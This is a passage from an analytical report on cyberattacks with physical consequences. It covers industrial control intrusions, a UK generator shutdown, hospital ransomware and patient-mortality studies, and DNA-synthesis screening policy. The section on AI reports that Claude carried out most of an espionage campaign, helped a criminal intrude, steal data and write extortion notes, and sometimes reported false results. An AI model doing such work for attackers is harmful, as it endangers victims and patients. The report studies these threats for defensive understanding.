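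This is believable for a crude disruption, and the July attacks show that one may not require AI. LevelBlue concluded that poor security settings, ordinary engineering software and public technical information can be enough to disrupt a utility. If so, AI might matter mainly by letting more people attempt such attacks and reach more sites.

It is less believable for attacks meant to destroy equipment or hurt people. An attacker with a script that can change a value on a controller still needs process knowledge to turn that change into serious damage. The agencies described attackers who were still collecting information about their targets and testing. If they are practising on operating plants, they also risk stopping one by accident before they are ready, as the Triton group did at a refinery in June 2017.

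The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026, including an attack that destroyed a food producer's compressors. That is more serious physical damage than anything US agencies have reported from the water attacks, and it happened at an ordinary company rather than a nuclear site. But one case does not show that destruction has become easy. The attackers may have known refrigeration or compressed-air equipment well, or they may have broken the compressors by accident while interfering with equipment they did not understand. How much AI could help depends on which is true, since a model that explains machinery is useful to an attacker who wants a particular result but largely irrelevant to a careless one.

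Dragos says some groups now go beyond gaining access and prepare to cause physical effects. This agrees with the August advisory, although Dragos sells protection for industrial systems and so has a commercial interest in the threat. The claim is also compatible with the view that know-how still limits attackers, since a group that has to spend months preparing does not yet have everything it needs.

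In the work that Palo Alto Networks attributes to CyberAv3ngers, preparations took about 18 months, apparently longer than the attackers spent inside the Ukrainian electricity companies before the 2015 power cuts. Toward the end, according to ThreatRoundup, one of the group's servers gained the ability to work with another family of industrial equipment every month from March to June 2026. A small team that previously needed a specialist for each manufacturer might manage this with AI, but a well-staffed state group might manage it without AI, so the timing alone does not show whether AI was used.

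The mild outcome in July also does not establish the limits of the attackers' abilities. They may have been unable to do more than lock operators out and interrupt some equipment, or they may have wanted only to alarm the public or to avoid provoking the United States by causing deaths. It is similarly unclear whether the Russian group that gained access to energy companies, and apparently never used it, was unable to do harm or chose not to.

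### A British power plant

An energy company in Britain may also have suffered a physical shutdown. The Telegraph reported on August 22 that hackers linked to Iran had forced a power plant offline for four days in July. Most of the later coverage relies on that report, according to SecurityWeek.

The UK government has confirmed part of this account. Energy minister Michael Shanks acknowledged that a cyber incident had affected a small generator, but said that "there was no threat to the wider grid and nobody lost power", according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). Shanks called the generator tiny. Media reports described it as a gas plant of about 15 megawatts that runs when demand is high, according to LevelBlue's *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat* (2026).

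Shanks did not confirm the length of the shutdown in these statements, and as of August 24 the government had not publicly blamed Iran. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was understood to have received no outage reports from regulated power station operators. However, Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) cites the Telegraph as saying that the centre learned of the incident. Both could be true if the plant is too small to fall under the reporting rules.

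Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, told Axios he had medium confidence that the same group had carried out the British and American attacks. Palo Alto Networks later found that CyberAv3ngers had targeted the British energy sector, which is consistent with his assessment. Neither his assessment nor this finding confirms that the group stopped this plant.

The missing technical details matter more here than who the attacker was. If the intruders switched the generator off through its controls, the attack would be a small version of the Ukrainian power cuts. If the owner shut it down as a precaution after finding intruders in the office network, the attackers may never have reached the industrial equipment. The four days offline would look the same from outside in both cases. There is no public evidence that AI played a part.

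### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but people chose the targets. This is the best-documented real intrusion campaign in which AI did most of the work, though it did not involve machinery.

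The model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Such mistakes waste time in espionage, but in an attack on a chemical plant they could set off an alarm or shut the process down.

Anthropic reported theft of information and no physical harm. In Assante and Lee's terms, the campaign belongs to the first stage, where an intruder gains access and learns about the target. It is still relevant to industrial attacks because a chemical manufacturer's files may include the engineering documents that an attacker would need for the second stage. The campaign is much stronger evidence than the August advisory of how far AI can automate an intrusion, since Anthropic could see what its own model was doing. The advisory is better evidence that attackers have used AI to target industrial equipment. Neither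 source documents an attack that AI carried from the first break-in to a physical effect.

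## Ransomware in hospitals and its effect on patients

The published accounts of Stuxnet, the Ukrainian power cuts and Triton describe no injuries. Attacks on hospitals have left much better evidence of harm, because hospitals record what happens to patients and insurers keep the claims. Most of these attacks use ransomware. In the working paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers between 2016 and 2021. They and others have since tried to estimate how many patients died as a result. The attacks in the main mortality studies happened before criminals had capable language models, so these studies measure the harm attackers could do without AI.

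### What stops when the computers stop

Hospital staff need the network to look up a patient's history, order a blood test, view a scan, dispense a drug or page a doctor. When ransomware disables the network, they go back to paper, and patients can suffer even if nobody tampers with a ventilator or an infusion pump. Nearly 75 percent of ransomware attacks on US hospitals affected care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*.

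Hospitals that cannot treat emergencies properly ask ambulances to go elsewhere, which is called diversion. The longer drive matters most to people with a stroke, a cardiac arrest or a serious injury, and it matters more in rural areas. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* found similar disruption at rural and urban hospitals, but the nearest hospital still working normally was four to seven times farther from the rural ones.

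Patients inside the hospital wait longer for test results. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital worker's post about a four-hour delay to a blood test for heart attacks. Missing records cause mistakes as well as delays. Doctors may not know about a patient's allergy or blood-thinning medication, and in some attacks cancer specialists had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.

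Cancelled treatment can harm patients long afterwards. At one American cancer service, visits for drug infusions initially fell by 63 percent after a ransomware attack. Patients partway through a course of radiotherapy are at particular risk, because tumour cells can multiply during the interruption. If such a patient dies a year later, nobody is likely to count the death as a result of the attack.

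Straw and colleagues listed 316 harms, 132 from 59 published studies in 13 countries and 184 from Reddit posts. The list includes disruptions that clinicians on the team judged to be a risk to safety, so the total is not a count of injured patients. The Reddit posts are also anonymous and hard to check. The review helps show how patients come to harm, but it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

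Hospitals' dependence on computers also causes trouble when there is no attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. About a fifth of the internet services they examined had a direct role in patient care. The study shows how widely hospitals depend on computers, but it doesn't show how many people the outage hurt because it didn't measure patients' health.

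### Three deaths and what became of each claim

On the night of September 11, 2020, an ambulance crew in Düsseldorf picked up a woman with an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. The university hospital could not accept her because of a ransomware attack, so the crew took her to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, according to CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*. She died soon after arriving. The Local reported that the longer journey had delayed her treatment by an hour. The attackers seem to have been targeting the affiliated university, and they handed over a key to unlock the data when police told them that lives were at risk.

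German prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation, and the woman's death was reported worldwide as the first caused by ransomware. The prosecutor Markus Hartmann concluded that she was so ill that she would have died at any hospital, based on an autopsy, consultations with doctors and a minute-by-minute reconstruction, according to Vumetric's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020). A lawyer quoted by Schneier on Security said it would be enough to prove that the attack had shortened a patient's life by a few hours. Even that is difficult to prove for someone who was already close to death.

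The Alabama case is older but came to public attention later. Nicko Silar was born at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile on July 17, 2019, during a ransomware attack that kept the hospital's network down for nearly eight days. Staff lost access to equipment that monitors fetal heartbeats, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cyberattack on Alabama hospital linked to 1st alleged ransomware death*. The baby had severe brain injuries and died nine months later. Her mother, Teiranni Kidd, sued, alleging that the failed electronic systems had kept the doctor from monitoring the birth properly and that the hospital had not told her about the attack (Associated Press, 2021).

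The hospital said any blame lay with the doctor, who knew about the attack. The doctor denied harming the baby. The two sides settled in April 2024, but Kidd soon went back to court, saying the hospital had not paid, according to This Week Health's *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement*. The alleged mechanism is more specific than in Düsseldorf, since the usual heartbeat display might have prompted an earlier delivery. But the settlement did not decide what caused the death, and no court has ruled on whether the display would have led to an earlier delivery.

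Of the cases in which ransomware has been blamed for harming patients, one in London has the most official support. On June 3, 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests and other laboratory services for hospitals and family doctors. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) reports that more than 11,000 appointments and planned procedures were delayed and that services were not fully restored until December. The attackers could cause this disruption without entering a hospital's own network because two large hospital groups and many family doctors relied on the same laboratories.

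A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed. This was the first time health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025). The trust had investigated the patient's care in detail, so its finding is much stronger than the early reports from Düsseldorf. But the delay was one of several contributing factors, and the trust did not say that the patient would otherwise have lived. The Independent reported that health officials also confirmed the attack had harmed 170 patients.

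Investigators can rarely establish whether an attack caused a particular patient's death, because people in hospital are often very ill and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person on a normal day. Large studies avoid this problem by comparing groups of patients, but they cannot show which patients died because of the attack.

### Patients who were already in hospital

The most important of these studies is *Hacked to Pieces?* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), the published version of the University of Minnesota working paper. They linked their list of attacks to records from Medicare, the US government insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The working paper covers 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals.

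Ransomware changes which patients a hospital treats, so comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading. In the working paper, the number of patients fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week, depending on the type of care, and 26 percent fewer arrived by ambulance. If the sickest patients go elsewhere, the hospital's death rate could fall even as its care gets worse. The researchers therefore concentrated on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have affected the decision to admit them.

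The study compares patients who were in the hospital when the attack began with patients whom the same hospital had admitted in the previous five weeks and discharged before the attack. The first group is sicker on average, because people with serious conditions stay longer. To account for this, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured the same gap at hospitals that were not attacked, in the same state but in a different hospital region, and subtracted it.

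In the appendix by Neprash and colleagues, the unadjusted death rate at comparison hospitals was 2.8 percentage points higher among patients still in hospital than among those already discharged. At attacked hospitals this gap was 1.2 points wider, and that difference is the estimated effect of the attack. After adjusting for age, existing illnesses, intensive care and other factors, the estimate is 1.27 points, an increase of about a third over the sample's average mortality of 3.74 percent.

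That estimate uses 278,301 admissions and has a standard error of 0.44 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points, or an increase of between about a tenth and more than half. The researchers also compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, and found an increase of 1.40 points, or 38 percent. This guards against bias from criminals picking hospitals that differ from others in some hidden way. The method still assumes that, without an attack, the gap would have been the same at both groups of hospitals. The researchers found no hospital characteristic that predicted the week of an attack, which makes the assumption plausible.

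Some details make the finding less certain. Without the two largest attacks, the first estimate falls only slightly, to 1.15 points, but is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The working paper, which used a broader group of comparison hospitals, estimated the effect at only 0.77 points, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on which hospitals are used for comparison. The working paper also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. This may be because some patients who would have died soon after going home died in hospital instead, or because deaths after discharge have so many causes that an effect of this size is hard to detect.

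The working paper reports a larger increase in mortality, between 36 and 55 percent, for the 31 attacks where news coverage mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. One would expect this pattern if the attacks were responsible for the increase.

Straw and colleagues quote the Minnesota team's estimate that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over six years, or about one a month. An earlier estimate was 42 to 67, according to SecureWorld (2024). The newer range understates the uncertainty. Its two ends are in the same proportion as the two main estimates (1.27 and 1.40 points), so it seems to reflect only the choice of comparison hospitals. Both ends imply that about 5,400 Medicare patients were in hospital when an attack began, and applying the full confidence intervals to that number gives about 20 to 120 deaths. These figures leave out younger patients and the many older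 Americans who get Medicare through private insurers.

Other studies have found no effect on mortality. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) examined the ransomware that spread through British hospitals in May 2017. Infected hospitals had about 6 percent fewer admissions, but the study detected no rise in deaths. That attack lasted less than a day, so it provides little evidence about outages of several weeks. A study in Straw and colleagues' review compared a hospital's annual results in years with and without an attack and also found no difference in mortality, but a rise in deaths over a few weeks could easily go undetected in annual figures.

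### Hospitals near the one under attack

On May 1, 2021, ransomware struck Scripps Health, a San Diego hospital group that accounted for about a quarter of the region's inpatient discharges. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments whose computers were working normally. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) studied cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals.

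| At the two neighbouring hospitals | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area, in minutes | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Cardiac arrests that began outside hospital | 10 | 22 | 12 |
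| Of these, patients who survived with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The San Diego study had no comparison hospitals. It attributes a change to the attack if the change starts and ends with the attack, which can be wrong if something else changed in the same weeks. Ambulance arrivals fit this pattern well, but total visits stayed high after Scripps had recovered. Part of that increase may have had another cause, such as the season or a change in infections.

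Despite the extra crowding, stroke patients got brain scans about as quickly as before, 18 minutes after arrival compared with 19. The study did not measure how long they had spent in the ambulance.

The cardiac arrest result is alarming but is based on very few patients. The proportion who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent, a statistically significant drop that would not have been significant if two more of the 22 patients had survived in that condition. Pham and colleagues used four years of earlier data to forecast 12 out-of-hospital cardiac arrests for May 2021, but the hospitals received 24. Cardiac arrests across the county did not rise significantly, which suggests that ambulances were bringing more of them to these hospitals. Longer journeys could explain the deaths, but the researchers lacked complete data on travel times and did not know whether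 bystanders had tried to revive the patients.

The evidence for the crowding is broader than the evidence for the deaths. Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, studied eight attacks that disrupted 15 California hospitals. Emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by up to 7 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*. That is less than half the increase in San Diego, where the attack closed off an unusually large share of the region's capacity.

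Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients who were already in neighbouring hospitals when an attack began. This is compatible with the San Diego result, because those patients did not need an ambulance, while a person whose heart stops at home depends on one arriving quickly. Still, a national increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals remains unproven.

### Why the attacker needs no process knowledge

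Ransomware can harm hospital patients just by interrupting the computer services their care depends on, because many of them get worse without treatment. The attacker needs no understanding of medicine. A refinery, unlike a hospital, is usually safe once it has stopped, so an attacker who wants to hurt people there has to make a physical process dangerous before the safety system stops it.

Hospitals can be disrupted without anyone intending it. The Düsseldorf attackers apparently did not know that they had hit a hospital, and a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted hundreds of hospitals by mistake. The makers of Stuxnet had to work out how false commands could break centrifuges. Someone attacking a hospital can skip that step, because hospitals already rely on computers for tests, drugs and emergency care, so an outage can directly affect patients.

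Attackers cannot control the result, because they cannot predict who will have a stroke that week or how well the staff will cope with paper records. Causing a particular injury, or altering treatment without anyone noticing, would take clinical knowledge, much as Triton took engineering knowledge. Each attack also seems to cause few deaths. The Minnesota estimates work out at roughly one Medicare death for each of the 74 attacks, and detecting those deaths took data on hundreds of thousands of admissions. Ransomware is therefore a poor model for a deliberate attempt to kill many people, but it is well documented that attackers who only want money can cause a few deaths.

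### AI in attacks on health care

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code programming tool against at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped find targets, collect passwords and get into networks. It also helped decide which data to steal, analyzed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the extortion notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts involved.

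The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' computers. This differs from the attacks in the mortality studies, because a hospital can keep treating patients after its data is copied. Anthropic reported no harm to patients.

Attackers can also harm patients by using their stolen data. Straw and colleagues describe an attack on Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, in which the attacker blackmailed patients with their therapy notes and contributed to one patient's suicide. After an attack on an American hospital network, criminals published nude photographs of breast cancer patients. An AI system that can sort through stolen files and write a threatening letter to each victim would make such blackmail easier, although neither case is known to have involved AI.

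Anthropic's report also described a seller with little apparent programming skill who used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. This case is closer to the kind of attack that stops care, but Anthropic did not link the software to an attack on any hospital.

AI help with hacking could matter more in attacks on hospitals than in attacks on industry, because hospital attacks require no knowledge of an industrial process. An AI model that gets an unskilled criminal into a hospital network has removed the main obstacle. But criminals had already reduced the skill required. McGlave and colleagues describe a business in which programmers write ransomware and others pay to use it, and attacks on US health care providers more than doubled between 2016 and 2021. AI may let criminals attack more hospitals, or negotiate with more of them at once, without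 making any single attack more deadly.

As of December 2026, investigators do not appear to have publicly connected any attacker's use of AI to a patient's injury. Such a case would be hard to recognize because AI developers can see how an attacker used their model but not what happened on the wards, and hospitals usually cannot tell what tools the attacker used. Harm also often goes unrecorded, because staff normally report it through the computer systems that the attack has disabled. Anthropic did not name the health care providers among the 17 victims it reported, so outside researchers cannot check whether their patients were harmed.

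## Intrusion into laboratories and DNA suppliers

The criminals who attacked Synnovis in 2024 harmed patients by delaying their blood test results. Laboratories and drug factories also grow living organisms and make products that people swallow or inject, and some specialists worry that an intruder could cause harm by tampering with them, for example by spoiling a medicine. There appears to be no public case of this. Known intrusions have stopped production and cost companies a lot of money, but the evidence for anything worse comes from security research and hypothetical scenarios.

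### The origins of cyberbiosecurity

Cyberbiosecurity is the protection of biological laboratories, data and production against computer intrusion. *Cyberbiosecurity* (Murch, So and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a separate discipline and defined it more broadly, to include supply chains, spying and the tracing of attackers. *Mapping the Cyberbiosecurity Enterprise* (Murch and DiEuliis, 2019) credited that article with introducing the term, although the article cites an earlier paper on the subject by Jean Peccoud and others.

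The FBI did much to start the field. In 2014 the FBI, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and a United Nations crime research institute published a report on the security of large biological datasets. The US National Academies held three workshops for the FBI between 2014 and 2016. Much of the early concern was about industrial espionage and the privacy of medical and genetic data, though the 2014 report also considered whether such data could help someone design a harmful organism.

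Murch and colleagues studied a working factory that makes protein-based drugs for clinical trials. They examined its production process, supply chain, computer systems and buildings as one system, and published only general conclusions. Any part of such a factory can have weaknesses, and there may be more than the owner expects. An attacker would have to enter the building to use some of them, so guards and staff vetting matter as well as network security. The team thought fairly simple measures would often reduce the risk considerably.

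The study covered one factory, and the researchers did not interfere with its equipment. It therefore shows that weaknesses exist, but not what an intruder could have done with them. The sponsor also told the team not to examine in detail how genetic data might be compromised.

Murch and colleagues complained that experts in biosecurity and cybersecurity generally knew little about each other's fields. As a result, a factory's network staff may not know which changes to a cell culture would be dangerous, and its biologists may not know which of their machines an outsider can reach.

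### How laboratories came to depend on networks

Fermentation tanks in a drug factory have sensors and controllers that hold temperature and acidity steady, using the same kind of control loop as a waterworks. Many laboratory instruments send their results directly to a shared computer system. In a remotely operated laboratory, often called a cloud lab, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment, so customers may never meet the people who run the machines.

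Ordering DNA works in a similar way. A scientist sends a supplier the sequence of letters that describes the wanted DNA, usually through a website, and the supplier makes the molecules and ships them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still regard this step, where digital information becomes physical genetic material, as the main point at which someone can stop misuse. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.)

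Before filling an order, responsible DNA suppliers use sequence screening to check for DNA linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, and customer screening to check who is buying and whether they have a legitimate reason. Both rely on software and digital records, so a supplier's computer security is part of its biological security, even if its staff handle nothing more dangerous than ordinary laboratory chemicals.

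### NotPetya at Merck

In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It destroyed data, though it looked like ransomware. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The American drug company Merck was one of the largest victims. According to *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025), the attack stopped Merck's production of critical vaccines for months and caused the company more than $1.3 billion in damage.

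NotPetya stopped Merck's factories by disabling the company's computers. Its makers were apparently aiming at Ukraine and did not need to know anything about vaccines. The case is strong evidence that an ordinary computer failure can interrupt the supply of medicines, as it can interrupt hospital care. There is no public indication that NotPetya altered any Merck product, so the case is not evidence that an intruder can secretly change a medicine.

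Borkar and colleagues also state that the lost production indirectly led to preventable suffering and death, but they cite no evidence for this. A long shortage could in principle cause such harm by leaving people unprotected. However, Merck borrowed doses of its cervical cancer vaccine from a US government stockpile, which reduced the effect on patients. Deaths would also be harder to prove than in the hospital studies. Researchers would have to find people who missed a vaccination because of the shortage and became ill, in some cases decades later.

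### The Tardigrade reports

In November 2021, BIO-ISAC, which shares security information among biotechnology companies, warned that malware it called Tardigrade had infected two biomanufacturing facilities that year. The investigators described the malware as unusually sophisticated, partly because it could change its own form and keep working without instructions from its operators.

Other security researchers soon disputed this. They thought the sample they had seen was a common attack tool that criminals had disguised in a familiar way, and was therefore not specific to biology. The victims remained anonymous, so outsiders had difficulty settling the question. Nobody publicly reported a contaminated product or an injury.

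Even if the first description was right, sophisticated software in a drug factory does not show that whoever wrote it wanted to tamper with drugs, because vaccine companies also had secrets worth stealing during the pandemic and could afford to pay a ransom. The case is weak evidence about physical or biological danger under either description.

### The Microsoft study of screening software

In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team published in *Science* the best-known research on DNA screening, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). The study, which did not involve a break-in, tested how well suppliers' screening software recognized proteins that AI tools had redesigned. It found that the software had missed thousands of redesigned variants of hazardous proteins.

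The team, which included people from DNA suppliers and screening software companies, developed and deployed improved algorithms, so the *Science* paper reported the problem and the fix together. *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page about the work written by Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, lists an internal report on the problem from October 2023, almost two years before publication. Software companies often fix security flaws before announcing them, but this practice was less familiar in biology.

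The study tested software and did not show that the redesigned proteins would have worked or harmed anyone. It matters because it showed a safeguard falling behind the technology it was meant to check. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organization that collects scientists' comments for journalists, thought the important point was that researchers had recognized the problem early.

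Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, largely the same team, published a follow-up in July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They concluded that the updated software is effective against the protein design tools now widely used, and cited a laboratory study with harmless proteins that gave further reassurance about what those tools can do. But they expect the current screening method to become less effective as AI design improves, and they want new methods ready before then.

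This is good news, with some reservations. Several members of the team work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. Their involvement probably helped the fix reach suppliers quickly, but it also means they were partly judging their own products. The team withheld the supplementary data as potentially dangerous, and researchers have to apply for access through IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization. The precaution is sensible, but it limits how many people can check the result.

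Another response is to watermark proteins as AI tools design them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof-of-concept method from Google DeepMind that does this without impairing the protein's function. DNA suppliers could use the watermark as an additional signal when they screen orders.

### Has a laboratory intrusion caused biological harm?

Borkar and colleagues distinguish two ways a computer attack could cause harm through biology. What they call weaponization by denial deprives people of something they need, such as a vaccine. Weaponization by corruption causes a factory, laboratory or supplier to produce something harmful.

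Denial has occurred in practice. Merck's vaccine production stopped, and a delayed blood test at King's College Hospital contributed to a patient's death. But Borkar and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of corruption, including one about a DNA supplier and one about a dairy. The factory study and the Microsoft research found weaknesses in systems that nobody had attacked. An attack chain that begins with an intrusion and ends with a dangerous biological product is therefore a hypothesis, because there is evidence for some of its steps but no public example of the whole chain.

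The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring. Experiments fail and batches spoil for many ordinary reasons, so a laboratory might not recognize tampering. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a spoiled batch. But an intrusion that made many people ill would be much harder to overlook, because health officials would look for the source.

### Growing exposure or physical barriers?

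Some writers think the danger is increasing quickly. Chitkushev, in *Cyberbiosecurity threats in the time of AI*, argues that AI tools, automated laboratories and equipment connected to the cloud give attackers more ways in, and that wrong digital inputs can directly change an experiment or a product. *The National Security Implications of Cyberbiosecurity* argues more broadly that joining biology and computing multiplies the possibilities for "new, combined threats".

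Borkar and colleagues therefore want the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, to agree on wider definitions. A biological weapon would then include computer code designed to help produce a harmful agent for hostile purposes, or to disrupt the supply of a critical biological product. They wrote the paper for a student and early-career competition sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, and the views are their own.

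The proposal would make clear that the treaty covers an attacker who produces a biological weapon by computer. But the part about corruption may add less than it seems, because the treaty already bans harmful agents "whatever their origin or method of production". The part about denial goes much further, since it could make some attacks on drug companies violations of an arms control treaty. Yet it might not cover NotPetya, which the paper calls a prime example, because NotPetya's makers do not seem to have designed it to disrupt vaccines.

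The opposing view is that physical work remains the main obstacle. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates planning a biological attack from physically carrying it out. Planning includes gathering information and choosing a design, while execution includes getting materials, handling them and releasing the agent. Batalis points out that much of the information chatbots offer is already available elsewhere, and that planning alone does not infect anyone.

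One view is that breaking into a laboratory's computers gets an attacker only a little closer to a biological weapon. An attacker who steals a document still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to handle the agent safely. Published protocols rarely include everything an experienced scientist knows, and an experiment can fail for reasons that are not obvious even to the person who designed it. Studies of people using AI to plan biological work provide some evidence of how much of this knowledge a model can supply.

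*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, takes a position between the two sides, saying that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". It lists laboratories, trained staff, specialized equipment, DNA suppliers and experimental testing among the remaining barriers, and says compromise of the supply chain can weaken them. But it does not measure how fast any barrier is weakening, which one would need to know to choose between the two sides.

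The disagreement arises partly because people are considering different scenarios. Someone who wants to make a pathogen faces all the physical barriers, and stolen files remove few of them. A legitimate factory already has materials and skilled staff, so someone who wants to interfere with it does not have to find them. That person would still need process knowledge and would have to get past the tests that manufacturers run before releasing a product, which serve somewhat like a refinery's safety system. More automation would matter in both cases if machines took over work that now requires trained people.

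As of 2026, the evidence supports sceptics who doubt that cyber intrusion would help someone build a biological weapon, but it also supports those who warn that intrusion can cause disruption. Attackers have repeatedly interrupted medical supplies and services without any knowledge of biology, while nobody has publicly shown that an intrusion removed the difficulty of making or handling a dangerous organism. This could change as remote laboratories become more capable.

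### Screening and security rules in late 2026

American policy on screening DNA orders developed slowly. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Suppliers began screening voluntarily in the 2000s, and the government first published guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that the policy be revised or replaced within 90 days.

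The replacement policy came 15 months late, on November 5, 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and DNA-making machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government is phasing in the rules, which take full effect in October 2027.

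The main change is verification, since suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the old framework. NIST will now set standards for screening and use red teams to test both the screening services and the suppliers. The Department of Health and Human Services will maintain a public list of approved suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Institutions that break the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

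The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. They must not run any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. This prevents some misuse but makes laboratories more dependent on outside computer services. A failure at one of those services could delay legitimate work at many laboratories at once, as the Synnovis attack did at hospitals.

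The 2024 framework already required steps to ensure cybersecurity and information security, according to *Manufacturers* (2024), a guide for equipment makers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. These steps matter because screening depends on trustworthy machines and records.

The new policy applies to people and organizations that take federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers may screen every customer anyway, and major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market. Bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would move toward such a law, but Congress has not passed either. NTI notes that a future administration could revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding.

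Other governments have made less progress. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. A bill in New Zealand has stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, although some of its largest suppliers belong to an international industry group whose members agree to screen.

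Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could spread abroad through trade. The United States buys about 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to meet its requirements to sell there. They think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. But they wrote before the November policy and were considering rules for the whole American market, so a policy limited to federally funded buyers will probably have less effect.

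*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants public information to be uncertain enough that a criminal cannot tell which supplier might let an order through. These goals conflict to some extent, because publishing each supplier's test results would help buyers and regulators but also reveal which suppliers had done badly.

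## A worked threat model of an attack on the US power grid

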